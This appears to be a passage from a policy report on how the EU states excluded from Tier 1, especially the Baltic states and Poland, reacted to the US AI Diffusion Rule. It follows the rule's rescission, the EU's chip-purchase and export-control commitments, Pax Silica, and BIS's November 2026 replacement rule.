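The AI Diffusion Rule left 17 of the EU's 27 members out of Tier 1. Thirteen of them had joined the EU in 2004 or later: the three Baltic states, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Malta and Cyprus. The other four were older members, namely Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. The 17 do not appear to have published a joint letter to Washington. The closest equivalent is the Baltic foreign ministers' statement. Otherwise the excluded governments complained separately and relied on the European Commission to negotiate for them.

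### The Commission's protest

The European Commission objected on 13 January 2025, the day the US announced the rule. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. De La Feld's *New clampdown on chip exports from the US* (2025) reports that they also thought it was in America's interest for the EU to buy advanced chips without limits. According to Evertiq, they had already shared their concerns with the Biden administration and looked forward to working with the next one.

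The Commission negotiates trade for all 27 members, so it could offer Washington things that no Baltic government could, such as lower tariffs on American goods. It was in a weaker position on diversion, BIS's stated concern. It could vouch for Lithuania's export controls but not enforce them, because national governments issue export licences and punish companies that break the rules.

### Poland asks for an explanation

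Poland was the largest of the 17 excluded EU states. Notes from Poland (2025) reports that its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, had promised only days before the announcement that the country would become a European leader in building "AI factories". After the announcement, his deputy, Dariusz Standerski, said that the Polish embassy in Washington had asked the US administration to explain the new measures. The administration does not seem to have answered in public.

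Like the Baltic states, Poland was far below its cap. PISM counted about 5,000 advanced GPUs there, mostly in universities and research centres, equal to a tenth of the 50,000-chip limit. Standerski put the share below 10% and said the limit would not hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026 but would be a problem in the long term. Poland had even more room than these figures suggest, because the cap applied only to new imports and the 5,000 chips were already in the country.

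Three Polish technology associations called the decision an "unpleasant surprise" in a letter to the US embassy in Warsaw (Polish Information Technology Society, *Letter to the United States Embassy*, 2025). They asked the US to move Poland to the first category but did not ask for the same treatment for the rest of the EU. Granting their request would have satisfied Warsaw, but the single market would have remained divided and the Baltic states would have lost their largest ally.

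CEPA, a Washington think tank, proposed that Trump's team announce at the Munich Security Conference in February that Poland and the Baltic states would move to Tier 1. It suggested that the four countries could in return spend more on defence AI and help with American complaints about EU regulation of technology companies. CEPA also wanted Washington to state any security concerns publicly, so that the four governments would know what they had to fix. The plan would have suited the Baltic states but left 13 other EU members in Tier 2. The US made no such announcement in Munich.

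Poland also held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU from January to June 2025. This let it set the agenda for meetings of national ministers but did not give it authority to negotiate trade with the United States. PISM recommended using the presidency and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides, to negotiate a change to the rule. It also advised the excluded EU countries to lobby together for Tier 1 status and to work with Nvidia and other American companies that opposed the rule. It is unclear how much of this advice Poland followed.

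### Baltic ministers in Washington

The three Baltic foreign ministers visited Washington together at least twice while the rule was open for comment. On the first visit, from 4 to 7 February, they met Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine and Russia, and many members of Congress. Latvia's Foreign Ministry published a detailed account of the visit that covers arms purchases, sanctions, liquefied natural gas and the Baltic states' disconnection from the Russian electricity grid. The account also mentions cooperation on 5G and quantum technology, and a meeting with a business association at which Baiba Braže, Latvia's foreign minister, encouraged American investment in AI, but it does not mention the chip rule.

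The second visit was more important. On 25 March, more than halfway through the comment period, Braže, Margus Tsahkna of Estonia and Kęstutis Budrys of Lithuania met Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, at US invitation. Estonian World's *Estonian FM to Rubio* calls this Estonia's first high-level meeting with a member of the new administration. Latvia's Foreign Ministry listed the main topics as military cooperation, defence procurement, NATO and peace in Ukraine. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Budrys in Washington, D.C.* adds economic and energy cooperation, which could have included chips, though it does not mention them.

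These published accounts are weak evidence that nobody raised the subject. Governments often leave complaints against an ally out of their press releases, and embassy staff usually handle technical regulations. Still, Latvia's account of the February visit names no one from the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, and Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had not yet taken office. The ministers also had more urgent business. The new administration was reconsidering American support for Ukraine, and they wanted US troops to stay in the Baltic, so they would have had good reason to let the Commission handle the chip rule.

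DIGITALEUROPE, which had criticised the rule in January, submitted its formal comment to BIS in May. The comment listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among the European countries in Tier 2. In the version it published on 12 May, DIGITALEUROPE urged the Trump administration to abandon its predecessor's approach. This went further than the Baltic ministers, who had only asked for changes to the list. BIS announced the end of the rule on 13 May, so the comment is very unlikely to have influenced the decision.

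### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and publish a formal notice later. Reed Smith (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told its staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. BIS also promised a "much simpler" replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

BIS said it was ending the rule because it would have stifled American innovation by placing heavy new requirements on companies, and would have damaged US diplomatic relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", as Kharon quotes the announcement. The second reason closely resembles what Baltic leaders had been saying since January. However, BIS did not name any European country, and "dozens of countries" could refer to any of the roughly 120 in Tier 2. Kessler said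 the administration wanted to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" but did not say which countries he meant.

On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US law. It also published a list of warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips, such as a sudden jump in orders or a delivery address in a residential area. The administration had dropped the country caps but had not relaxed its policy on China, and it still wanted sellers to watch for the kind of requests that Lithuania's largest Nvidia importer had described.

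### Why did the administration drop the rule?

Šefčovič later suggested that the EU had helped to end the rule. At a press conference on 21 August 2025, he said it was "one of the first issues" he had raised in trade talks with the United States. Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* also quotes him as saying that the countries in the second group "were not happy about it at all" and that he was glad the Americans "took it on board". There is no reason to doubt that he raised the issue early, but that does not prove that it changed the decision. He was also presenting a trade deal that day and had an interest in showing that talking to Washington produced results.

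The administration was under stronger pressure at home. Nvidia publicly opposed the rule, and in April seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw it. According to Jenner & Block, the senators argued that it burdened American companies and would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published five days before the announcement, named American companies that wanted to open foreign markets as the main source of pressure. Its examples of partner countries that had complained were India and Israel, which it called natural allies of the administration.

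The Gulf states also wanted more chips than the rule allowed. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were planning very large data centres, and Trump arrived in Riyadh on the day BIS made its announcement. The Gulf states had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, so dropping the AI Diffusion Rule did not give them free access, but it removed caps that would have limited what Trump could offer them. A Carnegie paper suggested that the administration might be tempted to bargain with each country separately, using access to chips to win concessions on trade or other matters. A published list with fixed quotas left less room for such bargaining than a case-by-case approach.

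The way the administration ended the rule is perhaps the best evidence that Europe's complaints mattered little. BIS could have satisfied the Baltic ministers by moving the 17 excluded EU states into Tier 1. The Carnegie paper recommended a similar change, with a larger top group that would include the whole EU, where it described the smuggling risk as low, and a clear route for other countries to join. The administration instead scrapped the whole system, which also removed the caps on India, Israel, Malaysia and about a hundred other countries. It wasn't trying to please the EU either, since Trump had announced a 20% tariff on EU goods in April.

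Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from both industry and allies as background to the decision to drop the rule. The allies' complaints added a diplomatic argument to BIS's commercial one, but the administration would probably have dropped the rule even if no European government had objected.

### Tighter European export controls

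A week later, all 27 EU member states agreed a political declaration on adding certain AI, quantum and semiconductor technologies to the EU's list of dual-use goods, which need a licence to leave the EU. This addressed American worries about diversion. Braže was to sign for Latvia on 22 May. The EU then informed the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international group that normally agrees such lists. Western governments had struggled to add new technologies through the group because it works by consensus and Russia is a member.

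Latvia's Foreign Ministry (2025) linked the declaration to US curbs on Nvidia chips. It still wrote that the US "intends to introduce" the curbs, although BIS had announced a week earlier that it would not enforce them. The ministry may have used an old draft or expected the promised replacement to contain similar limits. EU governments had been pressing for the new controls since 2022, long before the AI Diffusion Rule, so the rule was at most an extra reason to adopt them.

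### Forty billion dollars of chips

In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. That would buy 1.6 million H100s at the price of about $25,000 each that CSIS had used. The caps for all 17 excluded countries added up to 850,000. The $40 billion covers the whole EU, and neither side said how many of the chips would go to the Baltic states.

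As a condition of the purchase, the EU said it would work with Washington to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The US said it would "endeavor to facilitate" exports once these were in place. Šefčovič said American officials wanted to be sure that chips sold to Europe would stay there. He added that many European buyers were ready to accept safeguards against onward shipment.

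This is close to what the AI Diffusion Rule had required of individual Tier 2 governments in return for a higher cap, an option the Baltic ministers had not pursued. Under the August statement, however, the EU as a whole would meet the requirements, so Estonia and Finland would be in the same position. The Commission therefore secured the equal treatment the ministers had asked for, but only as a political commitment and after the US had dropped the caps.

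### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to coordinate supply chains for AI chips and critical minerals with its technology partners. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reports that Greece, Finland and Sweden joined before the EU. Greece had been in Tier 2 and Finland and Sweden in Tier 1, so membership did not follow the rule's tiers.

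EU governments disagreed about joining Pax Silica as a bloc. France was among the most sceptical and saw the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the EU to deal with Washington jointly. The Commission reassured sceptical governments that the declaration was not legally binding. It signed for the EU on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

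Estonia became an observer on the same day. The Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) reports that it also signed a separate declaration on AI. Nearly three dozen countries committed themselves in that declaration to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Tsahkna, who had called the chip restrictions "completely thoughtless and harmful" 17 months earlier, now said that Estonia was "involved in shaping the decisions". This overstated an observer's role, but Estonia had gained a place among the countries that the initiative describes as trusted partners.

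On 28 August 2026, the Lithuanian Government Chancellery's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026) set out a foreign ministry proposal that Lithuania go further and sign the main declaration itself. The ministry expected this to attract investment and help Lithuania's laser and photonics companies join semiconductor supply chains. Lithuania does not appear to have announced a signature since.

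It is uncertain whether Latvia has signed either declaration on its own account. Its Foreign Ministry has said that the country supports Pax Silica, and on 1 October 2026 Braže chaired a meeting of technology, energy and research representatives about how to use it, as the ministry reported in *Baiba Braže: Latvia must make use of Pax Silica* (2026). Whether Latvia has signed separately may make little practical difference, since the EU has signed for all its members and the main declaration does not entitle anyone to chips.

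### The formal end of the rule

BIS took 18 months to publish the formal rescission it had promised in May 2025. Until then, the caps remained in the regulations, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were still formally in Tier 2. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a "rule" and could not formally take effect until the administration submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked for this decision, and said companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In June 2026, Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS had still not issued a replacement.

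A supplier who shipped a large order to Tallinn in those months was therefore relying on BIS's promise not to enforce a regulation that still existed. The uncertainty does not seem to have deterred every investor, as Nebius's plan for a data centre near Tallinn became public in August 2026, while Estonia's cap was still in the regulations.

BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country caps, which it had never enforced, through a new interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule mainly covers remote access to chips, and BIS (2026) did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule in its press release. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS kept one of the old licence exceptions, for chip manufacturing, and its worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so buyers still cannot avoid US controls by ordering from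 Taiwan.

The new rule has no tiers. It restores the earlier licence requirements for countries of concern and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from the requirement for these five countries. None of the five is in Europe, but BIS can add others. The Carnegie paper had warned that smugglers would move elsewhere each time Washington restricted a new group of countries. If BIS became worried about AI chips passing through the Baltic to Russia or China, it could add one country without sorting the whole world into tiers again.

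For now, the provision most likely to affect a Baltic data centre concerns its customers. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Russia or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit, equal to about 760 H100s, is the same in Estonia as in Finland. BIS adds together sites that operate as a single network, so a cloud company with linked data centres in the two countries would have to count such customers at both.
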